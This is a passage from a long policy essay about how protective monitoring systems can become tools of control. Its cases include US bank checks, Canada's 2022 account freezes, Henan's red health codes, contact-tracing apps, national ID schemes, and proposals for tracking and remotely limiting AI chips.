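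A veto also shifts the work of enforcement onto the person refused. A government that wants to stop someone from travelling or spending money would normally have to find her and send an officer. At a checkpoint she comes to the operator, and if she is refused, she has to find out why and get the decision reversed. Banks have this power over their customers. A cloud provider that verifies who rents its chips would have it too, as would an issuer that can revoke an AI agent's credential.

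Several checkpoints protect people only if the operators decide separately. Suppose a city has five banks and each independently and wrongly refuses 10% of applicants at random. The chance that all five refuse the same person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five follow one shared list with the same error rate, the chance is one in ten. Whoever writes the shared list can shut a person out of every bank, which no single bank could do.

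### How bank checks grew

Know-your-customer rules for US banks developed over half a century. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 in response to tax evaders and criminals who used cash and secret foreign accounts. The act made banks keep records, and Treasury regulations made them report cash transactions above $10,000. The Treasury has never raised that threshold, although prices have risen more than sevenfold since. Banks therefore now report transactions that are much smaller in real terms, without any vote to extend the requirement.

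In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no legitimate expectation of privacy in records their bank holds. Two years later Congress gave customers some rights to object when federal agencies ask for their records, but exempted the reports that banks must file by law. A 1992 law let the Treasury require reports of suspicious transactions and banned banks from telling customers they had been reported.

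In December 1998 regulators proposed a rule called "Know Your Customer". Banks would have had to find out where each customer's money came from, work out what was normal for that customer and watch for departures from it. More than 200,000 people wrote to the regulators, nearly all of them to object, and the regulators withdrew the proposal in March 1999.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which required banks to verify the identity of anyone opening an account and check names against government lists of terrorists. It also extended anti-money-laundering duties to much of the rest of the financial industry. As in Sweden, lawmakers had resisted a wider power until an attack. Since 2018 a Treasury rule has required banks to build a risk profile of each customer and keep monitoring the account, which is close to what the public rejected in 1999. Know-your-customer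 checks at banks do not meet the first condition of the full pattern, because the public never asked for them and nobody can open an account without them.

### From opening an account to losing it

An American bank's checks run in five steps:

1. Identify the customer. The bank collects a name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verifies them. For a company, it also asks who controls the business and who owns 25% or more of it.
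2. Screen the name. Software compares it with government lists, including the Treasury's sanctions list. If a customer is on the sanctions list, the bank must usually block the money.
3. Monitor transactions. Software looks for unusual activity, such as repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, and an employee reviews the alerts.
4. File a suspicious activity report. If the bank suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more, it usually has 30 days to report it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. It may not tell the customer.
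5. Close the account. The law does not generally require this after a report, but the bank may decide that the customer is too risky to keep.

In the last step, the bank refuses to serve the customer, which takes much less evidence than a criminal charge. It does not have to prove anything, and the police may never look at a report it files. The customer may get a letter that gives no reason, and bank employees cannot tell her whether a report prompted it. She can look for another bank, but its software may be searching for the same warning signs.

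### How much crime the checks stop

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, along with 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions. Most suspicious activity reports probably lead nowhere. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed more than 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. That figure understates how often police use the reports, because they can also search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, and banks have an interest in showing that the rules are wasteful.

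A low success rate is hard to avoid when criminals are rare. Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money, and its software flags 90% of the launderers and 2% of everyone else. The software would flag 900 launderers and 19,980 lawful customers, so about 4% of the flagged customers would be guilty. It is useful for deciding whom to investigate, but if the bank closed every flagged account, it would expel about 22 lawful customers for each launderer.

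Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) estimates that anti-money-laundering rules worldwide affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Both figures rest on rough guesses about how much criminals earn. They also leave out crimes the rules prevented by making money too difficult to move, which could be a large benefit.

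The behaviour of launderers is some evidence that checks deter them. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to American charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after three laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Prosecutors said one launderer had favoured TD because its policies were the most permissive. He would have had no reason to choose a bank on that basis if checks at other banks had not hindered him.

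Bank records also help police after a crime. Barry MacKillop of FINTRAC, Canada's equivalent of FinCEN, told the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency that his agency's intelligence had contributed to more than 376 major investigations in the previous year (*Evidence*, 2022). He did not say how many would have failed without it. The staff of the American commission on the 2001 attacks found that the hijackers had opened accounts in their real names, and that no bank had filed a suspicious activity report on them beforehand. Their bank records later helped investigators trace the plot. Identity checks seem to be better at reconstructing crimes and making them harder to commit than at spotting them in advance.

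### Why banks drop lawful customers

Banks sometimes close the accounts of a whole category of customers, a practice called de-risking. Suppose a bank serves 1,000 money-transfer shops, earning $2,000 a year from each and spending $1,500 to monitor it. One of the shops launders money, which will cost the bank $1 million in fines, an average of $1,000 per shop. The bank loses $500 a year on each shop (2,000 − 1,500 − 1,000), so it closes all 1,000 accounts, although 999 of the owners have done nothing wrong. If monitoring cost only $900, the bank would make $100 on each shop and keep them all.

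The Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) supports this account. It identifies profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions and lists small money-transfer firms, charities that work in dangerous countries and foreign banks with little American business as the customers most affected. Some of these customers turn to cash or less regulated channels, so a rule against laundering can make even lawful payments harder for the police to see.

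Officials can also steer this power, and two US administrations have tried to do so in opposite directions. From 2013 the Justice Department's Operation Choke Point investigated banks and payment companies that served payday lenders and other businesses it associated with fraud. The department said it was pursuing fraud, while critics said it was using banks to shut down lawful trades it disliked. It ended the operation in 2017. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to stop banks from refusing customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business.

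### The Canadian account freezes

In late January 2022, hundreds of vehicles, many of them large trucks, converged on Ottawa to protest Covid-19 rules, including a vaccination requirement for truckers who crossed the border. The protesters blocked streets around Parliament for about three weeks, and other groups blocked border crossings. On 14 February, Justin Trudeau's government invoked the Emergencies Act, a 1988 law that no government had used before.

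The next day an emergency order told banks, credit unions, insurers and crowdfunding platforms to stop serving any "designated person", meaning anyone directly or indirectly involved in the banned assemblies, including people who supplied them with property. Each institution had to keep checking whether it had such customers and report them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or the intelligence service. None of this needed a court order. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Invocation of the Emergencies Act and Related Measures* (2022), the order also shielded institutions that complied in good faith from civil lawsuits.

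The RCMP gave institutions information on 18 people, 39 vehicles and 170 Bitcoin addresses. It counted at least 257 frozen accounts, according to Public Safety Canada's *Follow-up from SECU appearance of February 25, 2022* (2022). The finance department counted about 280 frozen financial products, including credit cards and lines of credit, worth about 8 million Canadian dollars in total. One payment company held nearly half of that money. By the RCMP's count, four or five accounts were frozen for every person or vehicle it had identified, though the institutions identified some of the customers themselves.

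The freezes also affected people who had not protested. The finance department acknowledged that banks could freeze a joint account even if only one holder had taken part. Government lawyers later argued that exempting joint account holders would have made the order easy to evade. Wealthsimple, an investment platform, felt obliged to freeze retirement savings, although it thought them unlikely to fund anything illegal. Banks did not have to notify customers, and some never did. The Canadian Bankers Association said banks had not relied on leaked lists of donors, and neither it nor the finance department knew of any account frozen by mistake.

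The banks could exclude people within days because they already knew who their customers were and could compare the police's names with their own records. The same order extended anti-money-laundering duties to crowdfunding platforms and required them to register with FINTRAC, which normally takes about 30 days. The government revoked the order on 23 February, before any platform had completed registration. MacKillop told the joint committee that he had seen no money laundering "per se" in the protests.

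The RCMP's *Enforcement under the Emergencies Act* (2022) states that the aim of freezing bank accounts was to "strongly encourage" people to leave the protests. Police began clearing central Ottawa on 18 February, so it's difficult to know how many people left because their accounts were frozen. Banks started releasing the money on 21 February and finished by 24 February.

### What the Canadian courts decided

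The Emergencies Act requires an inquiry after each use. In early 2023 the commissioner, Paul Rouleau, concluded that the government had met the legal standard. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, reports that he called the freezing of assets appropriate but wanted a clearer way for people to regain access to their accounts once they complied.

The courts disagreed with him on the main point. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that there had been no national emergency to justify using the Act. A three-judge panel of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the ruling in January 2026, in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026).

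The appeal judges also held that exchanging customers' information between financial institutions and the police without a warrant breached section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Section 8 protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. Freezing the accounts did not breach it, the judges held, because it protects privacy and not the use of property. They wrote that the order had "effectively deputized" the banks, which had to report customers on a mere "reason to believe". Besides supplying names, the RCMP told institutions to "leverage the news" to work out whom the order covered, which the judges found "troubling in the extreme". Customers had no procedure for challenging their designation.

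The judges suggested several safeguards the government could have used, including a higher standard of suspicion, approval before any information was shared and a way to contest the result. These would limit what banks and police could tell each other. It is less clear what protects a customer from the freezing itself, which can stop her from paying rent even if her bank shares no information. Saskatchewan argued that the government owed people due process before freezing their accounts, but the court declined to decide this because the province was only an intervener and could not raise a new issue.

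On 22 October, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal and the civil liberties groups' cross-appeals (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). The docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (Supreme Court of Canada, 2026) sets filing deadlines that run to May 2027 but gives no hearing date. Until the court rules, the legality of the declaration and the limits on sharing bank records remain unsettled.

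### Red codes in Henan

During the pandemic, people in China needed a green code on a phone app to enter public places and travel. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, says a red code was meant only for infected people and their close contacts. Such a check is designed to exclude people, which is useful if it keeps infected people off trains.

On 18 April 2022, customers of several rural banks, most of them in Henan province, found they could not withdraw their money. Many planned to protest on 13 June in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. According to Caixin's *Red Flag in Henan’s Bogus Red Health Codes* (2022), their health codes turned red when they arrived, or even when they made plans to travel. Several depositors told Luo (2022) that their codes were green when they left home and turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main railway station.

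Officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. The South China Morning Post reports that 446 of them had reached Zhengzhou and that the codes kept the other 871 from travelling. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, the city's investigators found that Feng Xianbin, who headed a department in its epidemic control centre, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, had made the decision. They had three others carry it out, including a deputy manager of the city's big data company. Feng was also a senior official of the local Communist Party commission for political and legal affairs, which oversees the police and courts, so protests were a concern of his other job.

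City authorities responded quickly, announcing an investigation on 17 June (Cao, 2022, *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud*). Five days later they said they had punished five officials (Reuters, 2022, *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors*). At least one lost his post. Legal experts told Sixth Tone that it remained unclear who was liable for the invasion of privacy.

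About two weeks after the punishments, some depositors' codes turned red again. Many said the codes went green as soon as they called the city's hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). Codes that a phone call could change can hardly have reflected a medical risk, but it is not known whether someone had set them deliberately. On 10 July a large crowd of depositors protested in Zhengzhou, and security forces and men in plain clothes violently broke up the demonstration in front of cameras. The authorities could evidently suppress a protest without the app, but in June five people had used it to achieve much of the same result quietly and without force.

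Henan meets three of the four conditions for a full case. The codes had a protective purpose, officials used them to control people, and the system made that much easier. But people could hardly lead a normal life without the app, so Henan is weak evidence about schemes that people choose to join.

### Who decides, how fast, and who can undo it

| | Canada, February 2022 | Henan, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
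| Who could order exclusion | Cabinet defined the group, police supplied names, and each institution decided whom to freeze | Two city officials, with three others to carry it out |
| Speed | Within days of the order | As soon as a depositor scanned a code |
| Appeal | No formal procedure; customers could ask their bank | No known formal procedure; in July a call to the city hotline often worked |
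| Later correction | Banks released all accounts within nine days; courts ruled against the government in 2024 and 2026, and an appeal is pending | Officials punished nine days after the planned protest; some codes turned red again in July |

Canada's decision involved many more people, and the government published its order. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency by 185 votes to 151 on 21 February. Because the order was public, Canadians had something definite to challenge in court, whereas the depositors in Henan had to work out what was happening by comparing their phones.

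The number of people involved was a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because the order gave banks little reason to refuse. It legally obliged them to freeze accounts and protected them from lawsuits if they froze the wrong one in good faith. The bankers' association told the finance committee that banks usually have some discretion when they suspect a customer, and that information from the police was very hard to dispute. The dozens of institutions between the cabinet and the protesters' money were all working under the same order and largely from the same names.

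In Zhengzhou, the party's disciplinary body punished individuals for misusing the health code system but left officials able to turn a code red. That ability mattered much less after December 2022, when China stopped requiring the codes in most places. Canadian judges instead examined the rule behind the account freezes, so their decision could restrain future governments if the Supreme Court upholds it. But the first ruling came almost two years after the freezes.

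Both responses came too late to help the people excluded. A depositor who could not leave Zhengzhou's station on 13 June missed the protest, whatever happened to Feng nine days later, and every Canadian whose account was frozen had it back before a judge ruled on the order. To help people in their position, an appeal would have to be decided within hours or days by someone independent of those who ordered the exclusion.

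## How often this happens and what has stopped it

Journalists wrote about Henan's health codes because officials had misused them. A register that does its job for forty years and then closes attracts almost no attention. Known cases are therefore a biased sample, and collecting more of them cannot show how often monitoring turns into control.

Suppose a country has 1,000 monitoring schemes and 100 of them become tools of control. Reporters, courts and historians uncover 80 of those 100 and write about 90 of the 900 harmless schemes. Anyone who gathered all 170 known cases might conclude that 47% of schemes (80 of 170) become tools of control, when the true figure is 10%.

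This difference would change which schemes a country accepts. In the enrolment example, each member gained 10 units. If there is a 10% chance that someone will turn a scheme against its members, the scheme is worth having as long as each member would lose less than 100 units from the abuse. At 47%, that limit falls to about 21. If the true chance is 10%, a country that assumes 47% would reject many schemes that would have left it better off.

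Someone who knew how much more often abuses come to light than harmless schemes could correct for the bias. In this example, the ratio is eight to one (80% against 10%). The known cases are 80 abuses and 90 harmless schemes, and dividing the 80 by eight gives 10 to 90, which matches the true rate of one in ten. Nobody knows the ratio for real monitoring systems, and when the systems are secret, abuses may be less likely to come to light than harmless schemes. Pflugerville's residents, for example, learned of the outside searches only through a records request. If only 5 of the 100 abuses in the numerical example had come to light, the known cases would suggest a rate of about 5%.

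### Counting every case

Researchers can avoid the problem by counting all cases of a given kind, not just the notorious ones. Writers who argue that war erodes civil liberties usually cite a few infamous decisions, above all *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld wartime orders against Japanese Americans. *Defending Korematsu?* (Tushnet, 2003) discusses a draft study that counted the Court's civil rights and civil liberties cases from 1941 to 1999. The government won less often in wartime than in peacetime. Even in cases that made the front page of *The New York Times*, people who alleged a violation won 60.4% of the time during wars and 56.3% otherwise, a difference that was not statistically significant.

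Tushnet doubts that this settles the matter. The count gives *Korematsu* the same weight as a case from the year before in which the Court sided with people convicted for anti-war statements. The Court may also refuse to hear the most troubling cases until a war is over. Any count of monitoring schemes would have the same weighting problem, because it would treat a library's borrowing records and the Dutch population register as one scheme each.

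Nobody seems to have counted how often monitoring that the public asked for later served concentrated power. The nearest substitute is research on states of emergency. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government declared it without grounds, broke the constitution's rules during it, or prolonged it past the legal limit, so at most 115 ran unlawfully long. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and emergencies that followed political turmoil were more often unlawful than those that followed natural disasters.

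One of these findings reversed during the pandemic. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) finds that unlawful emergencies were then substantially more likely in democracies, and also more likely in countries with better rule of law. One possible reason is that stricter rules make more government actions unlawful. Classifying an emergency as lawful or unlawful can also be hard. A public inquiry found Canada's 2022 emergency lawful, two courts found it unlawful, and the Supreme Court has yet to rule.

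These figures are weak evidence about surveillance in particular. Most emergencies create no register, and Sweden expanded its wiretapping through ordinary laws, which a count of emergencies would not include.

### Emergencies that never end

Emergency powers can also lawfully last for decades. *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list kept by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, contains 91 emergencies that presidents declared between 1979 and January 2026. At least 47 were still in force in June 2026, including 24 of the 56 that began before 2016. But Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, about three years after it started.

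Each emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that presidents keep renewing them, and that Congress has almost never held the votes the law requires every six months. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis, which ended in 1981. In 2024 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it, but the full House never voted on it.

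A long emergency is not necessarily abusive. Most of those on the list are sanctions programmes that block the property of foreign officials, traffickers or armed groups. Goitein, a critic of President Trump's use of emergency powers, found surprisingly little abuse of them before 2019 (*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, 2025). Trump then declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term. She argues that he did so mostly to get around Congress, but his administration disputes this. If she is right, four decades of restraint were poor evidence of how a later president would act.

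Posner, in *Accommodating emergencies*, disputes the view, common among critics of emergency powers, that these powers work like a ratchet, tightening in each crisis and never fully loosening. He objects that the theory doesn't explain why powers should rise in a crisis but be unable to fall afterwards. He thinks long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of executive power, and points out that individual rights have grown too. His objection is weaker for monitoring infrastructure, because a camera network that a city has already paid for makes the next use cheaper, which provides a mechanism for the ratchet if someone wants that use.

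The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that these clauses make matters worse because worried legislators vote for a harsh law they expect to expire, then renew it without serious review. According to Just Security, an American legal website, 12 of the 15 "temporary" surveillance measures in the Patriot Act have become permanent law.

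Britain's renewal debates have been perfunctory too. In 2003, four members of the House of Lords spoke on whether to keep a power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*. A House of Commons committee later spent 32 minutes on renewing another set of anti-terrorism powers for five years. The detention power ended in 2005, after the Law Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against it.

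Lauenroth (2025) takes the opposite view in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, arguing that expiry dates would have narrowed the open-ended authorisations for military force that Congress passed in 2001 and 2002. Those laws had no sunset clauses, unlike the ones Berman studied, so the argument rests on a guess about how Congress would have behaved. The record of renewals is better evidence, and it is discouraging. But a sunset clause can work when few people still want the power, as happened with contact-tracing apps.

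### Covid-19 exposure apps

In 2020 Apple and Google built a contact-tracing system into their phones that left almost nothing for a government to reuse. Suppose Ana and Ben sit near each other on a train. Their phones broadcast random codes that change every few minutes, and each phone stores the codes it receives. If Ana tests positive and agrees to report it, her phone uploads the keys that generated her codes. Ben's phone downloads the keys of everyone who has reported an infection, finds a match and warns him. The server never receives a record that Ana met Ben. TraceTogether gave Singapore's health ministry such records.

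Many European countries adopted this design. The European Commission's *COVID-19 contact tracing and warning apps* reports that 22 public health authorities launched voluntary apps, under EU guidance that ruled out location data, limited storage to 14 days and called for deactivation after the pandemic. At the peak, 19 countries exchanged warnings through a shared gateway. They began to disconnect in late 2021, as temporary laws expired or governments dropped their apps, and the last left by February 2023. The EU then retired the gateway but kept a procedure for switching it back on.

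In Germany, the design of contact-tracing apps affected what data police could get. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Lessons from the App Store* (2023), a review of a cross-section of 34 countries, notes that German police used app data in an investigation. The data came from Luca, a commercial app that recorded visits to restaurants and other venues so that health offices could trace guests. Germany's official warning app used the Apple and Google system and had no such guest list, so the same police force, under the same law, could not get useful data from it.

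Besides the police request in Singapore, the institute reports that data reached commercial buyers in the United States and that India made its app, Aarogya Setu, part of a health data and identity system. That makes four of 34 countries, or about 12%. This is a minimum, since the institute gives these cases as examples. It doesn't show a government gaining control over the app's users in any of the four.

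Regulators and legislators stopped other uses. In June 2020 Norway's data protection authority ordered the country's first app to stop and its data to be deleted. HuffPost reported that fewer than 15% of people over 16 had downloaded the app, which the authority considered too few to justify the risk to privacy. Norway joined the European gateway in February 2021 with a new app. Australia's law on its app, COVIDSafe, included a strict end date, according to RMIT's *Why did this $21 million COVID-tracing app fail?*. When the government shut the app down in 2022, the government had to delete the registration and contact data, Information Age reported.

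However, these apps were easy to give up because many had stopped being useful. *Implementing and Maintaining a SARS-CoV-2 Exposure Notification Application for Mobile Phones* reports that use of Finland's app fell in 2021, as vaccinated people no longer had to observe full quarantine and some regions stopped issuing the codes that users needed to report an infection. The app closed in June 2022. COVIDSafe had too few users for anyone to gain much from keeping it. According to *Learning From the Past to Improve the Future*, its uptake stayed at 28% of the population between September 2020 and September 2021, while TraceTogether's rose from 42% to 90%.

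### Germany's 1983 census

West Germany's parliament unanimously passed a census law in 1982. The law made answering compulsory and let local officials use the answers to correct the population registers and pass some of the data to other authorities. Hundreds of groups called for a boycott. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census in April 1983, two weeks before it was due to start, and gave its final judgment that December.

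The court accepted most of the census but struck down the comparison with the registers and some of the transfers. It reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them may stop doing things they have a right to do, such as attending a meeting. It also held that computers could combine records so easily that personal data could no longer be considered trivial. From this it derived a right to "informational self-determination", under which people in principle decide how others use their data, and any exception needs a clear law.

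West Germany held a revised census in 1987, with a stricter separation between statisticians and other officials, despite another boycott campaign. The court had blocked the use of census data for other purposes but allowed the collection itself. European courts have treated Sweden's surveillance laws similarly. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Naarttijärvi calls these courts the main limit on the Swedish government's ambitions, but notes that they examine safeguards more than they forbid surveillance outright. Such rulings protect people only while their government obeys courts, so they would not have helped Dutch Jews in 1941.

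Public refusal also mattered. Parliament had seen nothing wrong with the law, but the campaign made it a national issue before officials had collected a single form, so there was no database to dismantle and no clerk whose work depended on one.

### South Korea's real-name rule

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. The government wanted to curb online abuse, which many Koreans blamed for the suicides of several celebrities. The rule at first covered sites with at least 300,000 daily visitors, and the government later lowered the threshold to 100,000. Google avoided the rule in 2009 by disabling uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube.

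The risks soon became clear. In January 2009 prosecutors had a blogger known as Minerva arrested over his gloomy posts about the economy, though a court acquitted him that April. It is hard to know how much the rule contributed to his arrest, because investigators can also trace people through internet addresses. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular services, Nate and Cyworld.

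The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. It found no evidence that illegal posts had meaningfully declined, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites that did not require names. The rule had burdened everyone's anonymous speech and put their data at risk for very little benefit. A court ended this rule too, but five years of disappointing results made the decision much easier than it would have been if abuse had halved.

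The reversal was incomplete. A similar rule for political comments during election campaigns remained in force until the court struck it down in 2021, and the court could not recover the details that hackers had already taken.

### Britain's second identity card

In 2006 Tony Blair's government passed the Identity Cards Act, which created a National Identity Register and a card meant to combat terrorism, illegal immigration and fraud. The government planned to enrol people when they applied for a passport, much as Vivian had tied the wartime register to rations.

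The cost was in dispute from the start. *The Identity Project* (Davies, Hosein and Whitley, 2005), a large assessment coordinated at the London School of Economics, put the ten-year cost at between £10.6 billion and £19.2 billion, while the government estimated about £5.8 billion. The assessment also examined the technology and the likelihood of a boycott. In 2009 ministers promised that the card would never be compulsory for British citizens, and began selling it to volunteers in Manchester for £30.

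Both the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats promised to scrap the identity card scheme, and after the 2010 election they formed a government together. Parliament repealed the Identity Cards Act that December. In February 2011 officials wiped and shredded about 500 hard disks and 100 backup tapes that held the details of some 15,000 people. Cardholders did not get their £30 back. The government kept biometric permits for foreign residents, many of whom could not vote in the election.

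The election ended the card scheme, but the small number of cardholders made it easy to end. Few people lost a document they relied on, and no bank or ministry had reorganised itself around the card. Aadhaar had spread much further by the time India's Supreme Court first ruled against making it compulsory, and the requirements returned. Timing seems to matter more than who intervenes. The German court acted before the census began, while American towns that cancel their Flock contracts cannot undo the searches that other agencies have already run. Britain's wartime card is an exception, because it ended after more than twelve years.

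### How the cases compare

The table scores the main cases against the four conditions for a full case. The last column marks cases that clearly meet three conditions and at least partly meet the fourth.

| Case | Asked for or joined freely | Protective aim | Later control over those recorded | System made control easier | All four, at least loosely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's wartime card | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | |
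| Aadhaar | Yes, at first | Partly | Yes | Yes | ✓ |
| Swedish surveillance laws | No | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | |
| TraceTogether | Yes, at first | Yes | No | – | |
| Dutch population register | No | No | Yes | Yes | |
| Afghan biometric records | Mostly no | Yes | Probably | Probably | |
| Flock cameras | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | ✓ |
| Canadian bank checks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Henan health codes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
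| Apple and Google exposure apps | Yes | Yes | No | – | |
| West German census | No | No | No | – | |
| South Korean real-name rule | Partly | Yes | Partly | Probably | |
| Britain's 2006 card | Yes, by volunteers | Yes | No | – | |

On a strict reading, none of the thirteen cases meets all four conditions, including the two marked ones. Aadhaar's promoters offered access to services as much as protection. The people who lost rations in Jharkhand were mostly victims of a badly designed check, and there is no sign that officials wanted to control them. In the Flock case, there is little evidence of control over drivers.

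Writers and courts had already singled out most of these cases, so two in thirteen is not an estimate of how often the pattern occurs. The table is more useful for showing where the worst harm came from. The Dutch register, the Canadian freezes and the Henan codes each gave someone clear power over the people recorded, who had little or no choice about being in the records. Freely chosen systems have done less proven harm so far, but some are much younger and may become harder to refuse, as Aadhaar did.

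## Monitoring computing power

Most of the systems described so far recorded people. Compute monitoring tracks AI chips and reaches people only through the firms that own or rent those chips. Nobody has to give a fingerprint or install an app. This makes it less dangerous to individuals than a population register, as long as the rules cover only very large data centres.

### Why chips are the target

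A government that wants some control over AI could try to regulate data, algorithms or finished models, but people can copy all three and send them abroad in minutes. Chips are harder to hide. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that four properties make compute unusually easy to govern:

- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity.
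- It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to deliver a chip.
- It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count the chips and work out how many operations (single steps of arithmetic) they can perform.
- Very few firms can design the most advanced chips, manufacture them or build the machines that manufacture them.

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, says it is healthy to suspect a bias towards AI developers. The paper it summarizes has nineteen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI.

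The small number of suppliers makes monitoring practical, since a government needs the cooperation of only a few companies. It also makes a refusal harder to get around. A customer refused by one bank can try another, but a data centre operator refused by Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, has few other suppliers.

### Four levels of monitoring

Proposals for compute monitoring differ greatly in what they would reveal and what they would let an authority do. From least to most intrusive, they are:

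1. Chip sales and location. An authority records who bought each advanced chip and checks that it is still where it should be.
2. Reports of large training runs. A developer or cloud provider tells the government when training a model takes more than a set number of operations.
3. Verification of the kind of work. An inspector checks whether chips are training a new model or running a finished one, and whether the work stays within agreed limits.
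4. Remote limits. A chip stops, or works only up to a cap, unless an authority permits more.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The threshold was lower, at 10²³, for models trained on biological sequences, because such models might help people design biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union still requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

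An inspector could learn something about the kind of work a data centre's chips are doing without reading any of it. Sastry and colleagues point out that data centre operators already count customers' chip-hours for billing. Chips that run a finished model for the public need constant internet traffic, while chips that train a model usually read data stored on site. Finding out what a model is for would take much deeper inspection, because a chip handles only a long sequence of very simple instructions.

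*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the most far-reaching proposal for remote limits, a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would make dangerously large training runs technically impossible. The proposed tools include a cap on the operations a chip can perform, hardware that shuts down a large cluster remotely or automatically when it passes a threshold, and offline licensing, under which chips need a valid licence to keep working. The paper argues that losing control of an advanced AI system could do irreversible harm, so punishing the developer afterwards would be useless.

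That is a serious reason, but licensing also changes who has to act. To close a data centre today, a government normally needs a legal order and someone to enforce it. If the chips needed a new licence every 30 days, an authority could close the data centre within a month by not renewing the licence.

### What a reply time reveals

A location check uses the maximum speed of signals to work out how far away a chip could be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

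Suppose the server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip there would need nearly 20 milliseconds to reply. A 10-millisecond reply therefore shows that the chip is not in Hainan. A 25-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 2,500 km, so it could be in Hainan or in the next building on a slow connection.

Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so an owner gains nothing by slowing the reply. To make the chip seem closer, the owner would have to answer from another machine near the server, using the chip's secret key. This may be possible. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted.

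Servers in several cities can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. But cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, and every unexplained tenth of a millisecond adds 10 km of uncertainty. CSET, the Georgetown centre that assessed the method, estimates that it is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News. Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres, is across a narrow strait from Singapore, so a check might not show whether a chip is in Malaysia or Singapore.

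The reply time also does not show who is using the chip or what they are doing with it. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the chip stays where it is and passes the check. To stop this, regulators also need identity checks on cloud customers. For anyone worried about surveillance, however, the main merit of a location check is that it collects nothing about the people whose questions the chip is answering.

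### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers want location checks on chips because smugglers get around export controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

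The Chip Security Act, a bill that dates from May 2025, would order the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sold abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options:

- audits, in which inspectors visit the data centre
- attestations, in which companies formally state where their chips are
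- location signals, which a chip would send when it comes online

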